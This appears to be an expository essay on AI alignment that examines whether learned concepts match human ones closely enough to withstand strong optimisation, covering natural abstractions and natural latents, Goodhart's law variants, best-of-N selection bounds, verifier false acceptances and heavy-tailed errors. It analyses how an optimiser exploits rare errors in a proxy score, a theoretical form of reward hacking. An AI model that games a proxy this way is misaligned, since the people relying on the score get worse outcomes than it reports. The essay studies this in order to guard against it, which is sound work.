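# When strong optimisation exploits small gaps between machine and human concepts

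## What it means to optimise for a concept that nearly matches

AI alignment is the field that works on getting artificial intelligence to pursue what people want. In many alignment plans, an AI learns a concept such as "honest" or "good for people", and its designers then aim the AI at that concept. The AI's version is the learned concept, and the version people have in mind is the human concept. The two may agree on almost every case that anyone checks, but they will rarely agree on all of them. The mismatch is the set of cases where they disagree, or the amount by which they disagree.

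Suppose an image program scores pictures for how much they look like a tree, and it agrees with people on 999 out of every 1,000 ordinary photographs, making mistakes only on things like coat stands and coral. It would work very well for sorting an album. But suppose an optimiser, a search procedure that can change any pixel, is then used to find the picture with the highest tree score. The agreement rate was measured on photographs that people happened to take, and the search isn't limited to pictures of that kind. It may return a picture of an oak, or a pattern that no person would call a tree but that scores higher than any oak. The result depends on where the program's errors lie and how large they are, and an agreement rate of 99.9% gives almost no information about either.

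### Why a machine's concepts might match ours

A serious argument, mostly from the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that the errors should be few to begin with. It starts from the account of abstraction in his *Alignment By Default* (2020), where an abstraction is a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. A tree is made of an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the field can't learn where each one is, because the random motion of the air in between drowns out that signal. Only a short description reaches them: a tree stands there, it is about so tall, and it has lost its leaves.

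A simulation of a forest that tracked every molecule would contain everything there is to know about trees, but to pick out the trees, someone would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules count as one. Wentworth calls that specification the embedding of the concept. In a fair variety of neural networks, the embedding of "tree" is simple, sometimes the activity of a single neuron. He explains this by noting that real systems cannot pass around the state of every molecule, so a system that predicts well has to work with summaries, and the useful ones capture what matters at a distance.

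The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this. In an interview on the alignment research podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth stated it in three parts: many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions; these are mostly the ones people use; and they come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance. On this view, "tree" is a natural abstraction, but an object made of one particular bit of Jupiter, one bit of Mars and one bit of somebody's hat is not.

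He argues this partly from how children learn words. By his rough count, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, so a brute-force learner would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have most of the candidate concepts before anyone supplies the word. That seems right, but babies all have the same kind of brain, so it is better evidence of convergence among humans than between humans and machines. The evidence for machines is that researchers keep finding recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and can often merge or graft separately trained networks. This supports a good deal of overlap, but it doesn't show how exact the agreement is.

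The hypothesis leaves room for disagreement about borderline cases. When Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked whether a whale is a fish, Wentworth answered that words refer to clusters of similar things. A whale is at the edge of the fish cluster and also in or near the mammal cluster, and "fish" can be well defined as a cluster without having a sharp boundary. This is fine for conversation but more worrying when an optimiser is at work, because a search for the highest score may not end in the middle of the cluster.

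Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have given the idea a mathematical form called a natural latent. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, set two conditions on it. The first, mediation, requires that the parts of a system become independent of one another once one knows the latent. The other is redundancy: each part alone must be enough to recover the latent. (A looser version of redundancy asks only that one can recover the latent with any one part missing. For a system of two parts the versions coincide.)

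Their standard example is a gas at thermal equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecular details of one chunk give no further information about a distant one. So temperature passes both tests. The bias of a loaded die passes only mediation when the parts are single rolls, because the rolls are independent given the bias, but one roll reveals very little about it. Larger groups of rolls reveal more. An earlier, less technical post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, treats "dog" this way. If the world's dogs are divided into random groups of a thousand or more, each group is enough to estimate what dogs are like in general, and the remaining details of one group reveal little about another. The fit is only approximate, but Wentworth and Lorell prove that such a latent still translates, at least approximately, between two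 agents who make the same predictions.

### Alignment by default

If the hypothesis holds, part of the alignment problem may be solved by default. Any data about what people want is only a proxy for what they want. Ratings, for instance, record what raters approved of, including their mistakes, and a system that learned from ratings alone might simply learn to predict raters. *Alignment By Default* describes an approach that could work better, in which developers first train a system to predict the world. This gives it a model of people and, with luck, a simple embedding of human values. They then train it on the ratings. The easiest way for the system to do well may now be to use the concept of human values it already has, in which case a little feedback would be enough to select that concept.

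Wentworth puts the odds of success at about 10% in the near future and perhaps 5% further ahead. The data has to be good enough to pick out human values but noisy enough that modelling the raters themselves brings no advantage, and he allows that no data may meet both conditions. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems, including neural networks, ends up with a simple embedding of human values after training for prediction. If that happens, he gives the feedback step a 10–20% chance of working. Multiplying the two gives 7–14%, which is consistent with his short-term estimate. He thinks the most likely failure is that people will select a system, by trial and error, for appearing to do what they want.

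These figures are one researcher's judgement, and the 70% is hard to interpret because Wentworth has since said that the post blurred the distinction between human values and their inputs, the things people care about. He told AXRP that he cares about trees, windows and his trousers, and not much about fluctuations in quantum fields. He is confident that inputs of this kind are natural abstractions, and later raised his 70% to at least 85% for that claim and the hypothesis together. He calls himself agnostic about whether the values themselves are natural, and his main reason for doubt is how much they differ across cultures.

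An AI could have excellent concepts of a tree and a person and still be somewhat wrong about what is good for the person. The evidence that machine and human concepts converge is strongest for ordinary objects, but the plans that most need a good match are aimed at values.

### What happens under pressure

The usual name for the danger is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy. In his wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone leans on it for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. Scott Garrabrant had proposed the four in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with height as a proxy for skill at basketball:

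- Regressional: choosing for a high proxy score also chooses for error in the proxy, so a top scorer has probably had a large error in its favour. Height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse than the best player, whom Garrabrant lists at 6 feet 3 inches.
- Extremal: at extreme scores the world is different, and the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
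- Causal: someone pushes the proxy up by a route that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims games the proxy. Hopeful players lie about their height.

Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, where the optimiser picks from a list without changing the world, so they are the basic cases for a learned concept. Extremal effects take two forms. In one, the proxy is too simple a fit to the cases its makers observed. A curve can track the data closely in the ordinary range because the terms it leaves out are small there, but those terms dominate further out. In the other, the actual relationship between the proxy and its target changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

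Manheim and Garrabrant say that how much this matters depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. The bit is a convenient unit for that power. If we draw 2^k cases from the base distribution, the ordinary spread of cases before any selection, and keep the one with the highest score, we apply k bits of optimisation pressure. Keeping the best of 1,024 cases therefore applies 10 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of candidates.

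Some errors in a score are harmless even under strong optimisation. Suppose the score equals true value plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero and equally variable. On average, half of any high score is then noise, so a case that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The score overstates the value of the top case, but more bits of optimisation still select a better case on average. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this regressional effect "by far the most benign" of the four for this reason, and advises continuing to choose the highest score when none of the other effects is present. That advice requires noise about as well behaved as in this example. A reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, denies that the regressional effect is a case of Goodhart's law.

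In Garrabrant's abstract example of the extremal effect, score and true value are again correlated normal variables, but no case can exist outside a circle of large radius around the average. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the radius is five standard deviations. With 13 bits of pressure, which means picking the highest-scoring case out of about 8,000, the winner's true value averages roughly 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. With 27 bits, or about 134 million cases, it drops to around 2.0. As the number of cases grows without limit, the winner approaches the point on the circle where the score is greatest, and the true value there is exactly average. The correlation across ordinary cases remains 0.8 throughout, so measuring it there would not reveal that the true value was going to fall.

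A mismatch is exploitable if optimising the learned concept harder makes outcomes worse by the human concept, and benign if it does not. Even with a benign mismatch, some of the apparent gains may not be real, as with half of those from the noisy score above. The average rate of agreement is not enough to tell the two kinds apart, because the difference depends on the shape of the errors and on which cases the optimiser can reach. An exploitable mismatch can also look benign under moderate optimisation, as the circle example still does at 13 bits.

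Must a learned concept match the human one almost exactly before anyone aims a strong optimiser at it? And which mismatches do no harm, however strong the optimiser? *Alignment By Default* gives one reason to want a near-perfect match: an AI with slightly wrong aims may design successors whose aims are even more wrong. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), David Manheim accepts that a fixed, imperfect measure will always diverge from the goal under unconstrained optimisation, so he would instead limit the optimisation or let people keep correcting the measure while it runs.

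## How selection multiplies a small average disagreement

The natural-latent theorem is the most precise argument for expecting a small mismatch, but it guarantees only that a concept translates approximately from one mind to another. Whether this guarantee helps under optimisation depends on what "approximately" means.

### The theorem and its error terms

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree exactly on how probable every observation is, but they may explain the observations with different latents. For a latent written Λ, mediation is the condition

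P(X₁, X₂, Λ) = P(Λ) · P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

which makes X₁ and X₂ independent given Λ. Few real concepts manage this exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall as a KL divergence between the two sides. To compute it, take the ratio of the probabilities that the two sides give to a case, take the logarithm, and average over cases drawn from the left-hand distribution. Mediation holds to within ε_med if this average is at most ε_med bits.

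Redundancy is the condition

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red

where H is the conditional entropy: the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain for someone who has seen only that one part. If ε_red is zero, either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Now take two latents, possibly from different minds. Λ satisfies mediation to within ε_med, and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε_red. The theorem is that

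H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

so anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′ with only that much uncertainty left over, on average. If Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is natural, Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's. If both are natural, each nearly determines the other.

X₁ and X₂ share information only through Λ. Both reveal Λ′, so the information in Λ′ must also be shared through Λ. To bound the error, the proof attaches one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂. Each copy adds an error of ε_red to the existing ε_med. Dropping X₁ and X₂ leaves two identical copies of Λ′ connected only through Λ, and identical variables can be independent given Λ only if Λ determines them. Any remaining uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is therefore at most the sum of the three errors. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse: if Alice wants this guarantee to hold for every latent Bob might use, her latent must be natural,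 because Bob could always use X₁ or X₂ itself as his.

*Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. A reader commenting on the paper's online post worked out that counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

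That is a very good translation on average, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair. These make up 6% of the coins, and each has roughly one bit of uncertainty, the most possible for a result with two possible values. Selecting coins for being close to fair therefore makes disagreement much more common. By the author's own calculation, the two batches give different medians for about 1.8% of random coins, but for the fairest coin out of 100, they differ about 45% of the time. The theorem still holds, but the selection favours the coins where the translation is most likely to fail.

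The same can happen with any concept the theorem covers, because H(Λ′ | Λ) is an average over the values of Λ, weighted by how often each occurs in the base distribution. A value that occurs once in 1,000 cases could leave 100 bits of uncertainty about Λ′ and add only 0.1 bits to the average. A small average therefore puts no useful limit on the error in any rare case.

### Two further gaps in the guarantee

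The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which no human and machine do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample to the obvious relaxation, which requires only that their predictions be close. Suppose a channel either copies a million random bits perfectly from input to output, or is broken and produces output unrelated to its input. One agent is almost sure that the channel copies, and the other is almost sure that it is broken, but each gives the other possibility a probability of 2^−50. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart in KL divergence, and each agent's latent is natural to within roughly a billionth of a bit. But the first agent's latent contains all million bits, while the second agent's is empty.

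A commenter there objected that these agents live in very different worlds, and that a language model's training data and a human life probably don't differ in that way. That seems a fair objection to treating the example as a forecast, but the example still shows that an average can reveal little about a rare exception. Someone drawing channels at random from the first agent's beliefs would need about 10^15 draws to expect one broken channel. The post also offers a partial repair, which is to build the latent by resampling each part of the system given the rest. Two agents with similar predictions then get similar latents, though the bound on their difference grows with the number of parts, and the post describes it as mediocre.

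The strict form of redundancy above is also demanding, because it requires a latent that can be computed from either part, and many useful latents are only probabilistic summaries. David Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, used language models to produce a computer-checked proof that whenever an approximate natural latent of the looser, probabilistic kind exists, a strict one exists too. The strict latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the looser one's. Commenters have since lowered the constant to 96, and it can't go below about 1.95. At 1,771, a total error of 0.01 bits could become nearly 18 bits. At 96, it could still become almost one bit, which guarantees almost nothing for a yes-or-no concept. The constant may well fall further, but even with the best possible constant, the bound would still cover only average error.

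### How much selection can magnify a rare error

Call the set of bad cases B, and let ε be its probability under the base distribution. Someone draws N cases and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N. The winner can be in B only if at least one of the N draws was in B, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − ε)^N ≤ Nε

With k bits of optimisation pressure, N is 2^k, so the chance of ending up with a bad case is at most 2^k · ε. Each extra bit doubles this bound. The argument doesn't depend on the score, so the bound holds even for the worst possible learned concept.

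It also holds when someone picks at random from the top 2^−k of all cases. Restricting attention to a set with probability 2^−k can multiply the probability of anything inside it by at most 2^k. (This is the idea behind the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced.)

The exact effect on a single case is known too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, assume that no two outputs have the same score. If F is the probability that a random draw scores no higher than a given output, and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-N returns that output with probability

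F^N − (F⁻)^N

The output's original probability is F − F⁻. The formula gives at most N times that probability, and it approaches this limit only for rare outputs near the top of the ranking. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences between the selected and original distributions. Its bound on the most pessimistic of these is log N, which is consistent with the factor of N here.

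Researchers often report optimisation pressure as a KL divergence instead, and for best-of-N many have used the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, a few draws are enough to find it, and more draws change almost nothing. The true divergence therefore never exceeds one bit, even though the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so rare that the same one seldom turns up twice, as with long texts. For N = 1,024, which is 10 bits of selection, the formula gives about 8.6 bits.

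KL divergence and the factor of N can give very different pictures of the danger, because KL divergence is an average, while the factor of N limits how much more likely any single case can become. By the author's own arithmetic, best-of-86 has a KL divergence of at most 5 bits and picks a one-in-a-million bad case at most 86 times in a million. But another optimisation method could move the distribution by the same 5 bits and put 29% of the probability on that case. A small KL divergence is therefore much weaker protection than a small N, unless we also know how the optimiser works.

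### The same 0.1% in different places

Suppose that 0.1% of cases are worthless by the human concept, and that the learned concept gives every one of them the top score. The two concepts then agree on 99.9% of ordinary cases. Best-of-N returns a worthless case whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. That probability is 0.1% for one draw, 9.5% for 100, 63% for 1,000, and 99.995% for 10,000 (just over 13 bits of pressure).

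The result changes completely if the same 0.1% is elsewhere in the ranking. The author calculated all the figures in this table.

| Where the 0.1% of errors are | Best of 1 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless cases with the top scores | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Worthless cases with scores spread like everyone else's | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
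| Worthless cases with scores just below the top 1% | 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| Good cases wrongly given the lowest scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Chance that the selected case is worthless.*

In the second row, the learned concept does not distinguish worthless cases from the others, so selecting on it makes them neither more nor less common. Harder search therefore does not make things worse, but it also does not eliminate the worthless cases for a designer who wants none.

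In the third row, the worthless cases score above 98.9% of all cases but below the top 1%. The best of around 100 draws often scores near that range, so the risk rises to 35 times its starting level. A stronger search reaches the top 1%, where the learned concept is right, and the risk almost disappears. Strong optimisation is therefore safer here than moderate optimisation, contrary to the usual worry, but only because the very top of the ranking is sound. A designer who saw the failure rate rise in a test at 100 draws would probably, and wrongly, expect 10,000 draws to be worse.

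So 2^k · ε is an upper bound on how often selection returns a bad case, and selection gets near it only when the errors are among the top scores. They could plausibly be there, because an error that raises a case's score also raises its rank. The bound also leaves out how bad the case is, which matters just as much, particularly for heavy-tailed errors, which are usually small but occasionally enormous.

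### False acceptances and false rejections

The last row of the table is a different kind of mistake from the others. A wrong definition usually excludes some things it should include and includes some it should exclude. Wentworth made this point on AXRP about modularity, the degree to which a system divides into separate parts. A wrong definition of it would miss some modular systems and count some that aren't really modular. If the learned concept works as a yes-or-no test, it can pass a bad case, which is a false acceptance, or fail a good one, which is a false rejection.

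Language models give a practical version of this. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and a verifier, such as a set of unit tests for a program, decides which attempts to accept. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct attempts at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f. One attempt is therefore both correct and accepted with probability τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits a random accepted attempt, its chance of success after N attempts is

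(τp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The right-hand factor, the chance of having anything to submit, approaches 1 as N grows. The success rate therefore levels off at τp/s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct.

False acceptances can be counted as a share of wrong attempts or as a share of all attempts, and the difference matters here. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) keeps separate terms for the first, the rate, and the second, the mass. Take a verifier that accepts every correct attempt and 0.1% of wrong ones. If the model gets a problem right half the time, 99.9% of accepted attempts are correct. That falls to 91% if the model is right once in 100 attempts, and to about 50% if it is right once in 1,000 (all this report's own arithmetic). If the model can't solve the problem at all, every accepted attempt is wrong. The verifier's error rate is the same throughout,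 but as correct attempts become rarer, errors make up a larger share of what it accepts.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that the proportion of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts are independent. The easy problems get solved early, so the problems still open after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where an acceptance is more likely to be a mistake. When the analysis included a penalty for submitting wrong code, more attempts soon brought smaller returns and then negative ones, and with a high enough penalty the best number of attempts was zero.

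*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reaches a similar result for training data in mathematics. The chance that an answer is wrong, given that it passes the verifier, equals the probability that an attempt is wrong and passes anyway, divided by the overall pass rate. If only about one attempt in N passes, this division multiplies that probability by N, the same factor as in the ceiling above. When human experts rechecked a sample of accepted answers, they found that a larger share were wrong where the model had needed more attempts to get an accepted answer. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

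False acceptances do less harm in small searches. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that they lower the success rate by at most N times their average rate, where N is the number of attempts. With ten attempts and a rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point. But this result assumes that the system chooses at random among accepted attempts, and many systems submit the one with the highest score instead. If the wrong attempts that pass also score highest, the success rate on any problem where they can occur falls towards zero as N grows, rather than levelling off at 91% or 50%.

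False rejections mostly increase the number of attempts needed. Suppose that one attempt in 100 is correct and that the verifier never accepts an incorrect one. If it accepts every correct attempt, the chance of finding a solution within 100 attempts is 63%. If it rejects half the correct attempts, the chance falls to 39%, and it takes 200 attempts to get back to 63% (again the author's own arithmetic).

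Wrongful rejections do more harm when they fall on the best cases. If a learned concept of a good novel rejects the most original 0.1% of novels, and those are also the best ones, a search using that concept will never return a masterpiece, however long it runs. It can still return a novel better than 99.9% of the rest. The loss is real, but the mismatch is benign because searching harder never makes the result worse.

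### When errors come in different sizes

Most concepts people care about come in degrees, so the learned concept can be slightly wrong about many cases or very wrong about a few. The usual summary is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the learned score and the true value, averaged over the base distribution. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how badly best-of-N can go wrong for a given mean squared error.

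Let w be the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a case. The factor is never more than N, and its average over the base distribution is 1, so the average of w² is at most N. The average error after selection is the average of w times the error, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

average of (w × error) ≤ √(average of w² × average of error²) ≤ √(N · ε²)

where ε² now stands for the mean squared error. Suppose that values run from 0 to 1 and the typical error, ε, is 0.01. The expected error after selection can then be as large as 0.1 for the best of 100, and as large as 1, the entire scale, for the best of 10,000.

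The worst case for a given N is an error of size √(N · ε²) on about one case in N, which is rare enough to have little effect on the average but common enough for the search to find. If the mean squared error ε² is 0.0001, the worst case for 100 draws is an error of 0.1 on 1% of cases, and for 10,000 draws it is a total error on one case in 10,000. A designer who knows only the mean squared error can't tell whether the system has the first error pattern, the second or neither.

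More draws also make it more likely that the candidates include a good response. In the bound that Huang and colleagues prove, one part of the loss therefore shrinks roughly as 1/N, while the part due to errors grows as √N. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best compromise is an N of about ε^(−2/3), which gives a loss of about ε^(2/3). With ε at 0.01, that means around 20 draws and a loss of around 0.05. They also construct problems where the loss does grow as √N, so the growth isn't an artifact of a loose bound. These are worst cases, and a typical learned score may do much better. But someone choosing N may be unable to tell where the harm begins, especially for a particular prompt.

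When they tried best-of-N on grade-school mathematics problems with a general-purpose reward model, accuracy first rose and eventually fell as N grew. Their alternative penalises the system for putting far more weight on a response than the base model does, which in effect caps w. It guarantees a level of performance however many draws it makes, but that level still depends on the mean squared error and on how readily the base model produces good responses.

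### An error limit that holds everywhere

A different kind of accuracy protects against any amount of search. Write U(x) for the value of an outcome by the human concept and V(x) for its value by the learned concept. Suppose that the two differ by at most δ on every outcome the optimiser can reach. Let u be the best reachable outcome by the human concept and v the best by the learned one. Then

U(v) ≥ V(v) − δ ≥ V(u) − δ ≥ U(u) − 2δ

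The middle step holds because v has the highest learned value, and the outer steps use the limit on the error. Optimising the learned concept therefore loses at most 2δ compared with optimising the human concept directly. The proof doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so the same bound holds for a search of a thousand bits as for a search of one. If the search stops up to η short of the highest learned value, the loss is at most 2δ + η.

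The loss is at most the learned concept's error at v, the winner, minus its error at u, the best outcome, where a positive error means that the learned concept rates the outcome too highly. A loss can therefore occur only if the learned concept overrates the winner, which corresponds to a false acceptance, or underrates the best outcome, which corresponds to a false rejection. An error that is the same for every outcome causes no loss, because it leaves their order unchanged.

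If the maximum error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.02, however many draws are made. Limiting only the mean squared error gives a much weaker guarantee. With a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the error after selection can be as large as the whole scale at 10,000 draws.

Such a maximum is hard to verify because ordinary testing measures averages. If people check M random cases and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/M. To keep the ceiling for best-of-N at 5%, they would then need about 60N clean checks, or around 61,000 for 10 bits of pressure and 64 billion for 30 bits (the author's arithmetic). Running the search and checking what it returns would take far fewer checks, but that works only if people can recognise a bad winner, and only for searches no stronger than the ones they tried. The other way to get the guarantee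 is to shrink the set of reachable outcomes until the learned concept is reliable on all of it.

Suppose a designer is comparing two learned concepts that both score outcomes from 0 to 100. The first is off by one point on every outcome, either too high or too low. The second is exactly right except on one outcome in a million, which is worthless but scores 100. It scores no other outcome above 95. By average error the second concept is 10,000 times more accurate, and it is clearly better for sorting ordinary outcomes. Under 30 bits of selection, however, choosing by the first concept gives an outcome within two points of the best available, while choosing by the second is practically certain to give a worthless one. Before aiming a strong optimiser at either concept, the designer would do better to ask where its errors are and whether they are limited everywhere than how large they are on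 average.

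## How the size of rare errors decides whether real value rises or falls

The bounds on best-of-N above assume the worst possible arrangement of errors, and most learned concepts will do better than that. How much better depends largely on how often very large errors occur. To see why, let G be the real value of a case by the human concept, and let M be the score that the learned concept gives it. The error X is the difference between them, so

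M = G + X

We can apply optimisation pressure by discarding every case that scores below a threshold m. Keeping the top 2^−k fraction of cases applies k bits of pressure. As m rises, the average score of the remaining cases must rise, but their average real value may rise, level off or fall.

### When value and error are both normal

Suppose that value and error are jointly normal with mean zero. Let a be the variance of the value, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is positive if better cases tend to get more flattering errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that at high thresholds

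average of G among cases with M > m ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

The coefficient is the slope of the line that best predicts value from score. It equals the covariance of value and score, a + c, divided by the variance of the score, a + b + 2c. With a = 1, b = 0.04 and c = 0, it is about 0.96, so raising the threshold by one point adds about 0.96 points of real value. If c is 0.1, the coefficient falls to 0.89 because error makes up more of a high score. It rises to 1.07 if c is −0.1, because the score then understates how good the best cases are.

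The coefficient can't be negative when the error varies less than the value. The covariance c is at most √(ab) in size, which is less than a whenever the error's variance b is less than the value's variance a. The numerator a + c is therefore positive, and so is the denominator, because it is a variance. If the error varies more than the value, the coefficient can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and higher scores select worse cases. But that score also has a correlation of about −0.35 with value across ordinary cases, so anyone who tested it would notice.

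Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between score and value among cases scoring above a threshold falls to zero as the threshold rises. In the example with b = 0.04, the correlation is 0.98 across all cases, about 0.68 among those scoring above 5, and about 0.1 among those scoring above 50. Real value keeps rising throughout. The correlation falls because the remaining scores bunch together just above the threshold, so most of the variation in value among those cases has nothing to do with the score.

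### An error of 20, once in a million

In the second example, the value is still standard normal, but the error is 20 with probability one in a million and zero otherwise, independently of the value. Score and value correlate at 0.9998, and the mean squared error is 0.0004, a hundredth of what it was with the normal errors. Ordinary tests would favour this score. The table compares the two examples, using the author's own calculations.

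| Threshold | Average real value, normal errors | Average real value, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 9.7 | practically 0 |
| 25 | 24.1 | 5.2 |

Only about 0.29 cases in a million score above 5 on real value alone, and their mean real value is 5.2. One case in a million scores above 5 because of an error, and the mean real value of these cases is zero. The mean across both groups is 1.2. Above 10, practically every score is the result of an error.

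The average real value peaks at about 4.1, when selection keeps one case in 46,000 (between 15 and 16 bits of pressure). By 20 bits, almost all of the gain is gone. A designer who tested the score up to 15 bits would have seen only improvement.

In the last row of the table, extreme selection starts to work again because no error is larger than 20, so a score above 25 requires both an error and a real value above 5. The average returns to its earlier peak at about 34 bits. Harder optimisation can therefore switch between helping and hurting more than once as the pressure increases, and a result about the limit may be of little use for predicting what happens in the range a designer can reach.

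### Why thick tails change the outcome

Whether selecting for a high score raises real value depends on the most probable way to get that score, as Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explained in their post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. Suppose that value and error are independent, that each has a standard normal distribution, and that they add up to a score of 10. A value of 5 with an error of 5 is then about e^25 times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10, because normal probabilities fall so fast at the extremes. Selecting for a high score therefore raises both value and error.

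If both densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), getting the whole 10 from one source is nearly four times as likely as an even split. A high score then usually comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. If large errors are more common than large values, it usually comes from error.

The boundary between these two regimes is exponential decay. An error is heavy-tailed in the formal sense if, for every t > 0,

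e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows

so that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential. Power laws, where the probability of an error above x falls like some power of 1/x, are the usual example.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) turns this intuition into theorems for errors that are independent of value. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average value of the remaining cases returns to its original level as selection strengthens. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value grows without limit. This second theorem covers the one-in-a-million example, because the errors there never exceed 20, but it does not predict the collapse at 20 bits.

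Real value can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases are far better than the rest. If such cases are more common than equally large errors, a very high score probably reflects high real value. Heavy-tailed error is therefore a problem mainly when real value has a thinner tail.

### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify outcomes by the correlation between score and value among the top scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation is close to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if it is negative, which makes it harmful. Most of their cases assume that error and value are independent.

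In one example, real values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Once the threshold is above 1, every remaining case has a positive error. Raising the threshold further adds the same amount of error to all of them, so average real value stops changing. If the average error is 0.01, average real value levels off at about 0.99, just below the maximum of 1.

With a power-law error, real value rises as selection tightens, then falls back to 0.5, its average without selection. The correlation between score and real value turns negative among top scores because, under a power law, errors large enough to pass exceed the minimum needed by an average amount proportional to that minimum. With a threshold of 10 and the exponent of 3.5 that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use for their graphs, a worthless case needs an error of at least 10 and exceeds it by 6.7 on average. A perfect case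 needs an error of only 9 and exceeds it by 6 on average. The worthless cases that pass therefore have higher scores on average than the perfect ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a strict rule of thumb from this. If score and value correlate at ρ, selection should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of cases. That is the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. But correlation alone can't set a safe limit, and the rule seems far too strict outside the setting that produced it. With the normal errors above, selection never starts to do harm. For the one-in-a-million score, the rule requires keeping at least 2% of cases, but real value keeps rising until selection keeps only 0.002%. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own example where value and error both follow power laws, the harm starts only at about 22 bits.

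El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. The measure used to choose the system underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure and the user's real satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The highest real satisfaction was 56,539, but the candidate that scored best on the measure reached only 986. The errors looked heavy-tailed, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a system and its users often produces such errors. One very simple simulation isn't compelling evidence for this, as they acknowledge, but it does show that one wrong assumption about how people respond can cause large errors.

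Majka and El-Mhamdi classify outcomes mainly by what happens to average real value as the threshold rises:

| Outcome | Correlation among top scores | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Falls to its minimum |

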